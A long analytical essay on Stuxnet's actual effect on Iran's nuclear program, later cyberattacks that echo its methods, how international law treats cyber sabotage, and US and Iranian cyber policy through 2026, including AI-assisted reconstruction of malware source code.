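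Iran also kept several cascades in A26 spinning without gas for months. This is weak evidence that engineers distrusted their controllers, because 12 cascades were already in that state in November 2009, long before Iran is known to have suspected the controllers. Engineers who distrust their instruments may also check everything twice and put off decisions, which inspectors' counts would not show. Measuring the effect would require records or testimony from the people who ran the plant.

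### Whether the attack helped Iran

Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, accepts that Stuxnet could have seriously damaged the centrifuges but calls the evidence that it did so "circumstantial and inconclusive". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found many claims that the malware had crippled Natanz but little verifiable evidence.

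Part of her case, at least as the press presented it, is overstated. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* says the number of operating machines has grown steadily since the attack. According to the IAEA's counts, the number fell from about 4,900 in June 2009 to below 4,000 in November, then barely changed until the autumn of 2010. It grew steadily only after that. Output did rise, and that supports her case better.

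Her argument about timing does not depend on these numbers. She points out that Iran was not about to make weapons-grade uranium in 2009 or 2010. If it had been, even a short delay could have given other governments valuable time to act. Because Iran was only stockpiling reactor-grade uranium, a delay of a few weeks did not affect any government's decisions, and the attackers gave up the advantage of surprise when they needed it least.

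One could reply that the attackers could not have saved Stuxnet for a crisis, because its code depended on a cascade layout that Iran began changing in 2010. A cyberattack held in reserve may no longer work by the time it is needed.

The claim that Stuxnet helped Iran on balance is harder to support. It requires that Iran gained more from the warning than it lost in centrifuges, for example by securing its controllers against a worse attack later. Iran did learn that an air gap would not protect it. But nobody can identify a later attack that this lesson prevented, and sabotage of its program continued. The evidence fits a small loss for Iran about as well as a small gain.

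The losses did not persuade Iran to slow down, and soon afterward it became bolder in one respect. On February 9, 2010, it began enriching uranium to nearly 20% at the Natanz pilot plant, and by November it had made about 33 kilograms, measured as hexafluoride. This brought Iran closer to weapons-grade material than making power-reactor fuel with more IR-1s would have. Iran said it was making fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, so the decision may not have been a response to the sabotage.

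In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Lindsay argues that weapons like Stuxnet are so complex to build that cyber offense is harder, and defense more feasible, than people usually assume. He thinks such weapons add only marginally to the power strong states already have over weak ones. In a passage quoted on the Cato Institute's website, he concludes that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

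The cost figures support him. If the operation cost at least $200 million, the low end of Slayton's "hundreds of millions", the attackers paid $200,000 or more for each centrifuge they broke. That somewhat overstates the cost per centrifuge, because the money also bought reusable knowledge and tools, and the valve version may have broken machines that nobody counted. But even if Stuxnet broke several times as many centrifuges, it was not a cheap way to destroy them.

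*Stuxnet revisited again*, a 2025 article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, treats the strategic importance of cyber operations as a product of politics and history, based partly on imagined usefulness. This plausibly explains part of Stuxnet's reputation. The officials who spoke of a two-year delay had run or inherited the operation, and they did not have to explain how they reached that estimate. They may also have meant the effect of the whole campaign since 2006 rather than the 1,000 centrifuges alone, which would make their claim harder to refute and just as hard to confirm.

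### The Israeli air strike that did not happen

Part of the case for Stuxnet is that it may have kept Israel from bombing Natanz. Sanger reported that the Americans brought Israel into the operation partly to dissuade it from attacking the site, and Israel did not bomb it in these years. If the operation prevented a war, it was well worth the money, even if it delayed Iran's program by only a few weeks.

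The sabotage deserves credit only if Israel would otherwise have attacked, probably between 2008 and 2010, and no public document establishes that it would have. Israel had good reasons to hold back even without the sabotage. The main halls at Natanz were deep underground, and by September 2009 Iran had admitted to building Fordow, near Qom, on a site first meant for emergency shelters. An attack on Natanz alone would have left Iran with a second plant to finish. Israel also had to consider retaliation and the objections of the United States.

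Events after 2010 count somewhat against the claim. By then Stuxnet was public, and by 2012 Iran was installing centrifuges faster than ever. If the malware had been the main restraint on Israel, the risk of an attack should have been highest then, but Israel did not attack. Other secret operations may have taken Stuxnet's place, or Israeli leaders may have expected sanctions to work, but either explanation makes Stuxnet less important.

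Lindsay argues that cyber options are most attractive when deterrence is intact, that is, when a government already fears the consequences of open force. His work suggests that the two governments may have chosen malware because they were already reluctant to bomb, in which case the malware did not avert a strike that was otherwise coming.

A weaker form of the claim could still be true. Israel's decision depended on how much delay its leaders expected, and they might have believed in two years even if the real figure was two months. Taking part in a joint operation also gave them access to American plans and a reason not to spoil them. The weaker claim seems plausible for perhaps a year or two, but it rests on the memories of unnamed officials who had reason to think well of their own work.

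### The agreement of 2015

The other political claim is that sabotage helped bring Iran into negotiations. Iran reached an interim agreement with six powers on November 24, 2013 and a full one in July 2015. Stuxnet deserves credit only if Iran would have refused those terms, or held out for better ones, had nobody attacked its centrifuges.

The order of events makes this doubtful. Between the attack and the interim agreement, Iran more than doubled its number of centrifuges. The expansion nearly stopped in the quarter after Hassan Rouhani became president in August 2013, when Iran added only four. The Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2013) treats the pause as a political decision that Iran could quickly have reversed, rather than a result of broken machines.

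Sanctions and diplomacy explain the change better. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions in June 2010, and American and European measures then cut deeply into Iran's oil sales and banking. Rouhani had campaigned on getting the sanctions lifted. The powers negotiating with Iran also accepted some enrichment on Iranian soil, which the Bush administration had ruled out in 2006. Sanctions and diplomacy were still putting pressure on Iran in 2013, long after it had replaced the centrifuges it lost to Stuxnet.

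A more careful claim is that sabotage bought time for sanctions to work. For that to be true, the delay must have been long enough to matter over the four years from 2009 to 2013, but the broken centrifuges account for less than two months of delay. Iran must also have been heading for a bomb, or for a plant so large that the powers would have given up on talks. Neither seems likely for 2010, though slower expansion in 2010 and 2011 may have left Iran with fewer machines to bargain with.

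The 2015 nuclear agreement took far more centrifuges out of use than Stuxnet did. It limited Natanz to 5,060 IR-1s in 30 cascades and banned enrichment above 3.67%, limits that the IAEA later verified. Even if 3,000 of the 19,505 centrifuges of 2013 were at Fordow, Iran removed over 11,000 from Natanz, more than ten times as many as Stuxnet broke. Iran stored them as spares, however, and could reinstall them. The limits also depended on the governments' continued support, and the United States withdrew in 2018.

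## 2010 to 2026: retaliation and the reuse of Stuxnet's methods

Albright and colleagues warned in 2010 that hostile states might copy Stuxnet. Whether any did depends on what counts as copying. Stuxnet's code could have spread, and so could the software flaws it used, the idea of attacking machinery through its controllers, and the willingness to do so. The code seems to have stayed with its developers and their partners, while criminals used one of the flaws for years. Iran hit back, though Stuxnet was only one possible reason. Later attackers struck power grids and a Saudi refinery, but nobody has shown that they learned how from Stuxnet.

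### Duqu, Flame and shared source code

In October 2011 the CrySyS laboratory at a university in Budapest sent Symantec a sample of malware it had named Duqu, after the "~DQ" at the start of its file names. Symantec found it nearly identical to Stuxnet except for its payload. One driver almost matched a Stuxnet driver byte for byte, and the attackers had signed another with a certificate apparently stolen from a company in Taiwan. Duqu was a spying tool that recorded keystrokes, mapped networks and by default deleted itself after 30 days. Unlike Stuxnet, it contained no code for industrial controllers. Symantec thought Duqu's operators wanted design documents that would help them prepare another attack like Stuxnet.

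Symantec concluded that Duqu's developers had Stuxnet's source code, the readable text that programmers write. Anyone could get the compiled program by then, but turning it back into source code that could be developed further took a lot of work. Duqu therefore came either from Stuxnet's developers or from people who had obtained the source code from them. Theft is possible, but no evidence of it has emerged. It would also have left little time to develop Duqu, because the earliest known Duqu driver dates from November 3, 2010, less than seven months after the last known Stuxnet release. Two of the six infected organizations that Symantec traced were in Iran, as one would expect if the same attackers were responsible.

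Flame, a spying program larger than Stuxnet, was found in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. Kaspersky first thought it had nothing to do with Stuxnet. Its researchers changed their minds after finding a link to Flame in a component of the 2009 version of Stuxnet, which had attracted little notice because the developers dropped it in 2010. Kaspersky's *Resource 207* describes two separate projects with different designs, whose teams shared the source code of at least one module. This is strong evidence that the teams cooperated. No outsider is known to have used Stuxnet's code to damage machinery.

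### The shortcut flaw

The worm Fanny used the flaw in Windows shortcuts before Stuxnet did, according to Kaspersky's *Attacks with Exploits*. The Equation Group, an English-speaking espionage group that many researchers link to the NSA, created Fanny in 2008. The worm used two zero-days that later appeared in Stuxnet, one in the 2009 version and one in the March 2010 release. The Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers probably shared these flaws, much as the Flame and Stuxnet teams shared code.

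Others began using the flaw within weeks of its discovery in June 2010. According to Securelist's *The echo of Stuxnet*, the first was Sality, a worm that placed malicious shortcuts in shared folders. Later users included Naikon, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, and Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to governments. Between November 2013 and June 2014, Kaspersky's products detected attacks using the flaw more than 50 million times, on over 19 million computers. Symantec had counted only about 100,000 computers infected by Stuxnet itself.

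In 2015, 27% of the Kaspersky users who encountered any exploit encountered the one for the shortcut flaw, or about 1.5 million people. In 2016 it was just under 25%, or about 1.1 million. DShield's *Highlights from the 2016 HPE Annual Cyber Threat Report* notes that HPE ranked the flaw as the most exploited of both 2014 and 2015.

These figures are better evidence of how long the flaw stayed in use than of how much harm it did. They count attempts that Kaspersky's software caught, and malware of this kind keeps recreating itself on a network, which may inflate the totals. The studies also probably counted differently, because the drop from 19 million computers in eight months to 1.5 million users in a year is so steep. Many of the computers were old or poorly maintained, and 64% of the detections in 2013–14 came from Windows XP. Microsoft was also partly to blame, because its 2010 update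 was incomplete and it did not finish fixing the flaw until March 2015.

The operation was responsible for some of this harm to people with no connection to Iran. The amount is hard to estimate, because criminals without the shortcut flaw would have used others. Kaspersky tracked more than 80 flaws that sophisticated attackers used from 2010 to 2016, and more than one group used about two-thirds of them. The criminals who used the shortcut flaw were spreading ordinary malware unrelated to industrial machinery.

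### Iran's attacks from 2011 to 2017

Iran had capable hackers before it knew about Stuxnet. In December 2009, after months of protests over Ahmadinejad's re-election, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army briefly took over Twitter's home page. Iran set up a Cyber Defense Command in November 2010, the same month Ahmadinejad admitted that malware had affected centrifuges. It added a Supreme Council of Cyberspace in March 2012. Stuxnet probably accelerated a buildup that had begun partly for domestic reasons.

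The table lists the main attacks from these years that American officials or security researchers have attributed to Iran, with possible motives other than retaliation for Stuxnet.

| Date | Target | What happened | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 to May 2013 | 46 American companies, mostly banks | Floods of traffic blocked their websites | Financial sanctions; the attackers cited an anti-Islamic video |
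| August 2012 | Saudi Aramco, the state oil company | Malware called Shamoon erased about 30,000 computers | An attack on Iran's oil industry that April; rivalry with Saudi Arabia |
| August to September 2013 | A small dam in Rye Brook, New York | A hacker gained access to its control system | None known |
| February 2014 | Las Vegas Sands, a casino company | Malware erased many of its computers | Its owner had suggested exploding a nuclear weapon in the Iranian desert |
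| November 2016 to January 2017 | Saudi government agencies and companies | New versions of Shamoon erased computers | Rivalry with Saudi Arabia |

In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and said that their employers worked for the Revolutionary Guards. Prosecutors estimated that the banks spent tens of millions of dollars dealing with the attacks, about what Slayton thinks Stuxnet cost Iran. But the attackers' method was crude and required no knowledge of the banks' internal systems. They sent so much traffic to the banks' websites that customers could not log in.

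Shamoon also differed from Stuxnet. It overwrote files on office computers with part of a picture of a burning American flag, and Aramco kept pumping oil. Only the intrusion at the dam involved industrial controls. According to the indictment, one of the seven men could read the water level and the state of the sluice gate, and might have been able to move the gate if it had not been disconnected for maintenance.

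The best evidence about Iran's motives is a leaked NSA briefing from April 2013, which the Intercept published in 2015. The NSA believed, based on intercepted communications, that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector, and that senior Iranian officials knew of the attacks. Its analysts could read messages that outsiders can't, and they had no obvious reason to blame their own side's operations in an internal paper.

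The NSA instead linked the Aramco attack to a similar one on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, and concluded that Iran had shown a clear ability to learn from what others did. Malware known as Wiper had erased computers at Iran's oil ministry and national oil company, and the developers of Shamoon used the word "wiper" for one of their components. So by the NSA's account, Iran learned how to destroy data, which Stuxnet did not do. Investigators never recovered a full copy of Wiper, but Kaspersky saw some similarities to Stuxnet and Duqu, so Iran may have been copying another part of the same campaign.

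We can't tell from the dates how much of this was retaliation for Stuxnet in particular. The first bank attacks came more than a year after Stuxnet became public, the same month Congress voted for sanctions on Iran's central bank. The attacks became almost weekly in September 2012, three months after Sanger's article attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel and two months after a European oil embargo took full effect. "Activities against the nuclear sector" could also include the killings of Iranian nuclear scientists.

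It is fair to call the bank attacks partly a response to sabotage, of which Stuxnet is the best-known example. There is less reason to say this of the Aramco attack, and almost none to say it of the casino attack, because the owner's remarks are enough to explain its timing. Iran would probably have used its hackers against the United States and Saudi Arabia without Stuxnet, though perhaps later or with more restraint.

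### Blackouts in Ukraine and a Saudi refinery

The idea of damaging machinery through its controls was public well before 2010. In 2000 a former contractor in Queensland, Australia, used a radio and stolen equipment to make a sewage system spill into parks and rivers. In 2007 American television showed a government test in which engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. Later attackers could have learned from these cases or thought of the idea themselves, so an attack on industrial equipment doesn't by itself show that the attackers were copying Stuxnet. Shared code, internal documents or testimony from the attackers would show it, but none has become public for any of the attacks below.

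On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had entered the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen passwords. They used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, and operators could see the cursors moving on their screens. The hackers also disabled the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so staff had to travel there and restore power by hand, which took up to six hours. The attack required careful study of the companies, but the hackers had little need of Stuxnet's example, because they operated the equipment as an employee would and didn't change a controller's program or hide what they were doing.

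A year later, malware called Industroyer cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It sent commands to substation equipment in the protocols the equipment used, so nobody had to operate the controls by hand. Dragos, an industrial security firm, compared it with Stuxnet because the developers had built knowledge of the physical process into the code. The firm later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable relays that protect the lines, perhaps so that equipment would break when operators restored the power, but the attempt failed. Stuxnet's valve version had also turned a protection system against the equipment it protected. This resemblance is more specific than the one Dragos noted, but it does not by itself show copying, because anyone who wants to break well-protected equipment has to deal with the protection first. In 2020 the United States charged officers of Russian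 military intelligence over both blackouts.

Triton, discovered in 2017 at a refinery and petrochemical complex in Rabigh, Saudi Arabia, was closer to Stuxnet in design. It targeted a Schneider Electric safety system that shuts down the process when conditions become dangerous. The malware added its own code to the safety controllers while the plant's program kept running, much as Stuxnet's valve version had done. That August, an error during the attack caused the controllers to shut down part of the plant, and the investigation exposed the malware. The United States has since attributed Triton to a Russian government research institute.

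FireEye, the security firm that first described Triton, described it as one of a series of attacks that began with Stuxnet, based on their effects and methods. Triton's developers had to learn the protocols of a different manufacturer's equipment, and Stuxnet's code would not have helped them do that. They could well have studied Stuxnet, as almost everyone in the field had, but this is a guess. Investigators never found a final payload, so the damage the attackers intended is also uncertain.

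### Whether Stuxnet is a blueprint

Langner made the most developed argument that such attackers were following Stuxnet. He wrote in 2013 that although the attack was specific to Natanz, its tactics could be used against other targets. It showed how to take control away from a legitimate program, deceive the operators and reach a guarded site through its contractors. On the controllers, the malware relied on legitimate product features instead of programming errors. Vendors are slow to remove features that customers use, so Langner expected these weaknesses to last for years. He also predicted that developers would package the methods into tools that people with much less skill could operate.

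One reply is that knowledge of the target is harder to obtain than code or general methods, as it was at Natanz. Langner accepts that Stuxnet itself needed a state's resources for intelligence, infiltration and, above all, testing.

But Langner thinks copycats would avoid such difficult targets. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few vendors, so an engineer who knows one plant knows a lot about others. Attackers who don't mind being noticed can also skip the costly concealment. They could make up for crude methods by hitting many sites at once, for example enough substations to bring down a grid.

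Some later events fit his predictions quite well. In April 2022, American agencies and security firms exposed Pipedream, a toolkit that could attack controllers from several manufacturers. It resembles the kind of package he described, though nobody is known to have used it for sabotage. In late 2023, hackers linked to the Revolutionary Guards broke into dozens of controllers of the same Israeli make, many of which had the default password or none. One controller regulated water pressure in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Another attack in the same period left about 160 households in County Mayo, Ireland, without water for two days. In January 2024, attackers sent false commands to heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, cutting heat to about 600 apartment buildings for two days in freezing weather.

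The water attacks needed hardly any knowledge of the target, and they did little damage. The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia spent months or years inside their targets' networks, and the known results were a few hours of blackout and accidental shutdowns. The mass attack on a grid that Langner worried about has not happened in the thirteen years since he wrote. So limited knowledge of the target does seem to hold back attackers who want to do lasting or hidden damage, while many more people can cause crude disruption.

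However, the public record may be missing the most successful attacks. Other plants may have had breakdowns that looked like poor workmanship, as those at Natanz did, and that nobody thought to investigate.

At a House subcommittee hearing on Stuxnet in July 2025, Zetter described a different kind of influence. She testified that Stuxnet had drawn attention to weaknesses in critical infrastructure that few people had noticed before. This is easier to defend than the claim in WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) that the code is still "serving as a blueprint that bad actors could follow". After 2010, security firms had a new reason to examine industrial controllers, and attackers as well as plant owners could read what they published. Stuxnet may well have influenced attackers mainly by making a neglected subject popular, but that kind of influence leaves few traces in code.

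### The source code published in September 2026

In September 2026 an unidentified researcher published reconstructed source code for Stuxnet on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* reports that the code came with build instructions and needs Windows XP or Windows 7. Seeing the payload work also requires the right Siemens software and, ideally, the hardware.

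It is unclear how good the reconstruction is, or whether AI helped to make it. Amir (2026), in *How the mighty have fallen*, says it drew on already public decompiled copies of the malware, which are compiled programs that software has converted back into readable code. Similar decompilations had been available since the early 2010s. Amir found no independent test of the reconstruction, and the claim that AI wrote it came only from commenters' suspicions.

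But AI systems can do this kind of work. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that the security firm Intezer had AI agents rebuild source code for a version of TinyTurla, a backdoor that researchers attribute to the espionage group Turla. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines, which when compiled matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions. A comparison tool rated the two programs 92.8% similar, and Intezer checked separately whether the functions behaved the same way. But TinyTurla is small, little more than half the size of the single component that connected Stuxnet with Flame. Intezer also did not publish how long the work took or what it cost.

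The publication gives a would-be saboteur very little new. Samples of Stuxnet had been public for sixteen years, and its payload was built for Natanz alone. Readable source code would save work for a team adapting the methods to another plant, but the team would still have to learn how that plant works, get the malware inside and test it, unless AI systems become able to do those things too.

The larger change may be in how investigators identify attackers. In 2011 Symantec could treat possession of Stuxnet's source code as a sign that Duqu came from the same circle, because source code was hard to recover from a compiled program. Shared source code becomes weaker evidence if AI agents can rebuild working source from any captured sample. A government that found a rival's malware on its networks could develop it further and use it against a third country, and the resemblance would point investigators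 to the original authors.

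## 2011 to 2026: how states and international law came to treat cyber sabotage

An attacker's identity matters to lawyers as well as investigators, because states create much of international law through their own conduct. The United States and Israel have never formally claimed Stuxnet or defended it legally, so it is a weak precedent in law. It may still be a strong precedent in practice, because other governments could see that the attacker broke into a nuclear plant and wrecked part of it without ever having to justify doing so.

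### Legal and practical precedent

A rule of customary international law forms when states generally act in a certain way because they think the law allows or requires it. Secret conduct contributes little to such a rule because the state responsible has not claimed a right that other states could accept or reject. Even an open claim can fail to change the law. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks a rule but claims an exception tends to confirm the rule.

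The UN Security Council never voted on Stuxnet, but it did vote on Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor. Israel openly defended the bombing as self-defense, and the Council, with American support, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Anyone who cites Osirak as a legal precedent has to account for that vote.

A practical precedent depends on what other governments believe happened and what consequences they think the attackers faced. After Sanger's article in 2012, few people doubted who was responsible. Iranian hackers disrupted American banks, partly in response, but no government imposed sanctions over Stuxnet. The secrecy may have made the example more attractive, because other governments could infer from it that a state could damage a rival's nuclear plant without having to defend the act in public.

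### Use of force or armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Most states and the International Court of Justice treat only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, published in 2013, is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to malware. It was written by a group of legal experts, led by Schmitt, whom NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia brought together in 2009. The manual, which is not binding on any state, lists Stuxnet among the events that drew governments' attention to the subject, along with the cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

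The experts agreed that any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is at least a use of force, according to a passage quoted in SecurityWeek. Schmitt told The Washington Times in 2013 that they unanimously considered Stuxnet a use of force. They disagreed about whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack.

Both positions are defensible. The experts compare a cyber operation with its conventional equivalent, and many lawyers would have called a bombing that destroyed 1,000 centrifuges an armed attack. But Stuxnet killed nobody, and Iran replaced the machines within months. The answer may also depend on whether lawyers may add together the effects of several operations, which Schmitt lists as unsettled in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*. This matters for Stuxnet because the campaign's designers probably wanted rotors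 to fail gradually over years.

| Legal category | Test | What the victim may do | Whether Stuxnet qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Scale and effects comparable to a non-cyber use of force | Protest, impose sanctions and take countermeasures short of force | Yes, according to all the Tallinn experts |
| Armed attack | Scale and effects of the gravest uses of force | Defend itself, by force if necessary | The experts were divided |

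The United States rejects the distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. On that view, if the experts were right that Stuxnet was a use of force, Iran had a right to use force in self-defense against the people attacking Natanz, to stop the attack or prevent the next one but not for revenge.

Fast16, the malware that falsified simulations, is harder to classify because it broke nothing. In 1999 Schmitt proposed a list of factors for judging such cases, and the Tallinn experts later adopted and extended it. The factors include how severe, immediate, direct, invasive and measurable the effects are, whether the operation has a military character, and how far a state is involved. Fast16 was invasive and probably served a military purpose, but nobody has measured any effect. Most governments that have published a position would probably not call it a use of force. France might, because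 under its 2019 position, penetrating military systems to weaken French defense capabilities could count as one.

### Anticipatory self-defense

One national position in *Use of force*, a collection kept by CCDCOE, the NATO center in Estonia, lists the usual grounds on which force is lawful: the state concerned consents, the Security Council authorizes it, or the state using force is defending itself against an armed attack. Iran did not consent. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions, but it did not authorize force, so the only remaining ground is self-defense.

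Iran did not have a nuclear weapon, so the argument has to rest on anticipatory self-defense, the right, accepted by some lawyers, to act before an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from a British raid on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". An operation that took years to prepare, and whose code waited weeks between attacks, doesn't fit that description.

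Most of the Tallinn experts preferred a looser test, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself against an attack the other side has decided to launch. This test suits nuclear weapons better, because enrichment can be quick and easy to hide, and a government that waits for clear signs of an attack may act too late.

Even so, the looser test requires that Iran had decided to attack, and American intelligence agencies then no longer believed it was designing a weapon. Israel had more reason than the United States to fear an Iranian bomb, but acquiring a weapon is not the same as deciding to use it. An argument that justified Stuxnet would also justify force against almost any hostile state with an enrichment plant, and few governments accept a right that broad. Neither the United States nor Israel has made the argument in public, so no government has had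 to answer it.

### What Iran and other governments said

Iran did not publicly claim to be the victim of an armed attack, and its officials played down the damage. A legal complaint would have required Iran to describe the damage and show who caused it. It would also have drawn attention to a plant that the Security Council had ordered Iran to shut down.

Russia complained more loudly. In January 2011 its ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, called on the alliance to investigate and warned that the malware could have caused another Chernobyl at Bushehr, the Iranian power reactor that Russia had built. No such accident happened, and Stuxnet's payload was not written to attack a reactor. Western governments mostly said nothing. Their silence is poor evidence that they thought the operation lawful, because they could avoid taking a position as long as nobody admitted responsibility.

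Iran did not state its own legal view until 2020, when the general staff of its armed forces declared that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage are uses of force. To call the Natanz sabotage a use of force under that standard, Iran would have to argue that the losses it played down in 2010 were grave.

### The UN norms and American plans

While diplomats were negotiating limits on cyber attacks, the United States was preparing for more of them. In October 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive on cyber operations. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it, and the Guardian published it in June 2013. In the directive, Obama told officials to identify foreign targets against which cyber operations would compare well with other instruments of national power. Operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths or serious damage to property,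 required his approval.

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Israel, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms at the UN. One is that a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed their report in December, the same month that hackers cut off power in Ukraine.

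The condition about international law weakens the norm considerably. A government that believes it is acting in self-defense can accept the norm and still attack a power grid. It is also unclear whether a plant like Natanz, which supplied no service to the public, counts as critical infrastructure. Victims can cite the norm when they protest, but they can't determine from it whether an operation like Stuxnet is forbidden.

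The American plan code-named Nitro Zeus shows what governments could still prepare for under such a norm. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) reported that the plan was meant to disable Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. It would have given Obama an alternative to full-scale war if Iran attacked the United States or its allies in the region. IBTimes UK's *US reportedly planned cyberattack on Iran's air defences and power grid* adds that the plan involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel, tens of millions of dollars and electronic implants in Iranian networks. The administration shelved it after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

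An attack on the grid would have raised a legal question that Stuxnet did not, because a blackout may not cause any physical damage. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* treats the absence of destruction as a strong reason not to call such an operation an armed attack, though some of the Tallinn experts disagreed in cases where the effects on critical infrastructure were severe.

According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nitro Zeus*, American intelligence agencies also had a narrower plan, which was to disable the Fordow enrichment plant with a destructive worm as a sequel to Olympic Games. It would have been a covert operation that only the president could authorize. Unlike Nitro Zeus, which was a preparation for war, the worm was meant as peacetime sabotage.

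In *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, Lin (2016) asked what should follow once such a plan becomes public. One difficulty is that Iran could not easily tell whether the implants belonged to a plan the Americans had abandoned or one they still meant to use. Iranian engineers who found malware in a power station's controls would have had good reason to assume that the Americans still meant to attack.

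### Attempts against North Korea

North Korea is the best test of whether the United States could repeat Stuxnet elsewhere. It had tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009 and was secretly building an enrichment plant. *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015), a Reuters report carried by The Star, cites people familiar with the operation who said the Americans tried to use a version of Stuxnet there at about the same time as the attack on Natanz. IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* says the attempt failed because agents could not get physical access to the program's isolated computers.

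The explanation is believable, because North Korea's program had far fewer outside links than Natanz, which Stuxnet probably entered through contractors. Outsiders also knew little about the North Korean plant, which American scientists first saw in November 2010. But the evidence is thin. Lawfare called the Reuters report much more lightly sourced than the original New York Times account of Stuxnet, and asked who had leaked the story and why.

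The United States later targeted North Korea's missiles. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program, in the hope of ruining test launches. The main evidence that this worked was that the Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in seven of its eight flight tests in 2016. The Soviet missile it was based on had failed in only about 13% of tests.

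How suspicious seven failures are depends on how often the missile would have failed without sabotage. If each launch has an independent chance $p$ of failing, the probability of at least seven failures in eight is

$$8p^7(1-p) + p^8.$$

If the missile failed as often as the Soviet original, the chance of a record this bad would be about four in a million. At a 50% failure rate the chance would be 3.5%, at 70% about 26%, and at 80% about 50%. A poorly made copy that North Korea had not flown before 2016 could well have failed most of the time without sabotage. The launches were also not independent, because engineers who test again within weeks of a failure may not have found the fault. The record is therefore almost as consistent with a bad missile as with sabotage.

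Later events count against any large effect. North Korea stopped flying the Musudan, moved to a different engine and tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile in July 2017, less than a year after the last Musudan failure. If sabotage contributed to the failures, it may have helped persuade the engineers to give up a poor design. The campaign may also have delayed the intercontinental missile by some months, but nobody has published evidence for that.

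### Continuous operations after 2018

Obama's directive treated a damaging cyber operation as an exceptional act that needed the president's approval. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with a classified memorandum that reportedly let the defense secretary approve many operations. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement, which called for constant contact with opponents in their own networks. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy used the phrase "defend forward" for disrupting attacks at their source, including attacks that fell short of armed conflict.

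The main justification for the doctrine was years of Chinese theft of secrets and Russian interference in elections, which earlier restraint had failed to stop. Most of the operations it covers, such as watching an opponent's hackers, exposing their tools or cutting off their servers, do much less damage than Stuxnet did. But once officers have standing permission to enter foreign networks, preparing for sabotage becomes part of their routine work.

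### Open threats in 2026

The American government has since become much more willing to talk about its own cyberattacks. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, the White House boasts of "supporting a globe-spanning operation to obliterate Iran's nuclear infrastructure" and takes credit for blinding its opponents during the operation to seize Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to an opinion piece published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cyber operations similarly hindered Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond during the American and Israeli strikes of February 28.

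CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* contrasts this tone with that of earlier administrations, which said little about offensive capabilities. The policy has changed less than the tone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. The White House also does not explain why the operations it lists were lawful. These operations are easier to cite than Stuxnet because the government admits to them, but without a legal claim they still provide little evidence of what the United States thinks the law allows.

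In August a presidential memorandum authorized vetted companies to break into and disrupt the networks of foreign criminal groups, under federal control (Mondaq, *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, notes that companies may not target hackers directed by a state. That limit may be hard to follow because some criminal groups also work for governments. Roussey (2026), in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations*, argues that this kind of private retaliation is unacceptable to France and that other countries shouldn't allow it either.

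On the night of October 11, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in more than 700 French supermarkets. According to ANI's *Unable to manage fridges*, food worth tens of millions of euros spoiled and several units caught fire. In November France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. AFP's *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026) quotes Iran's statement calling the accusation baseless and mentions similar incidents in at least 11 other European countries.

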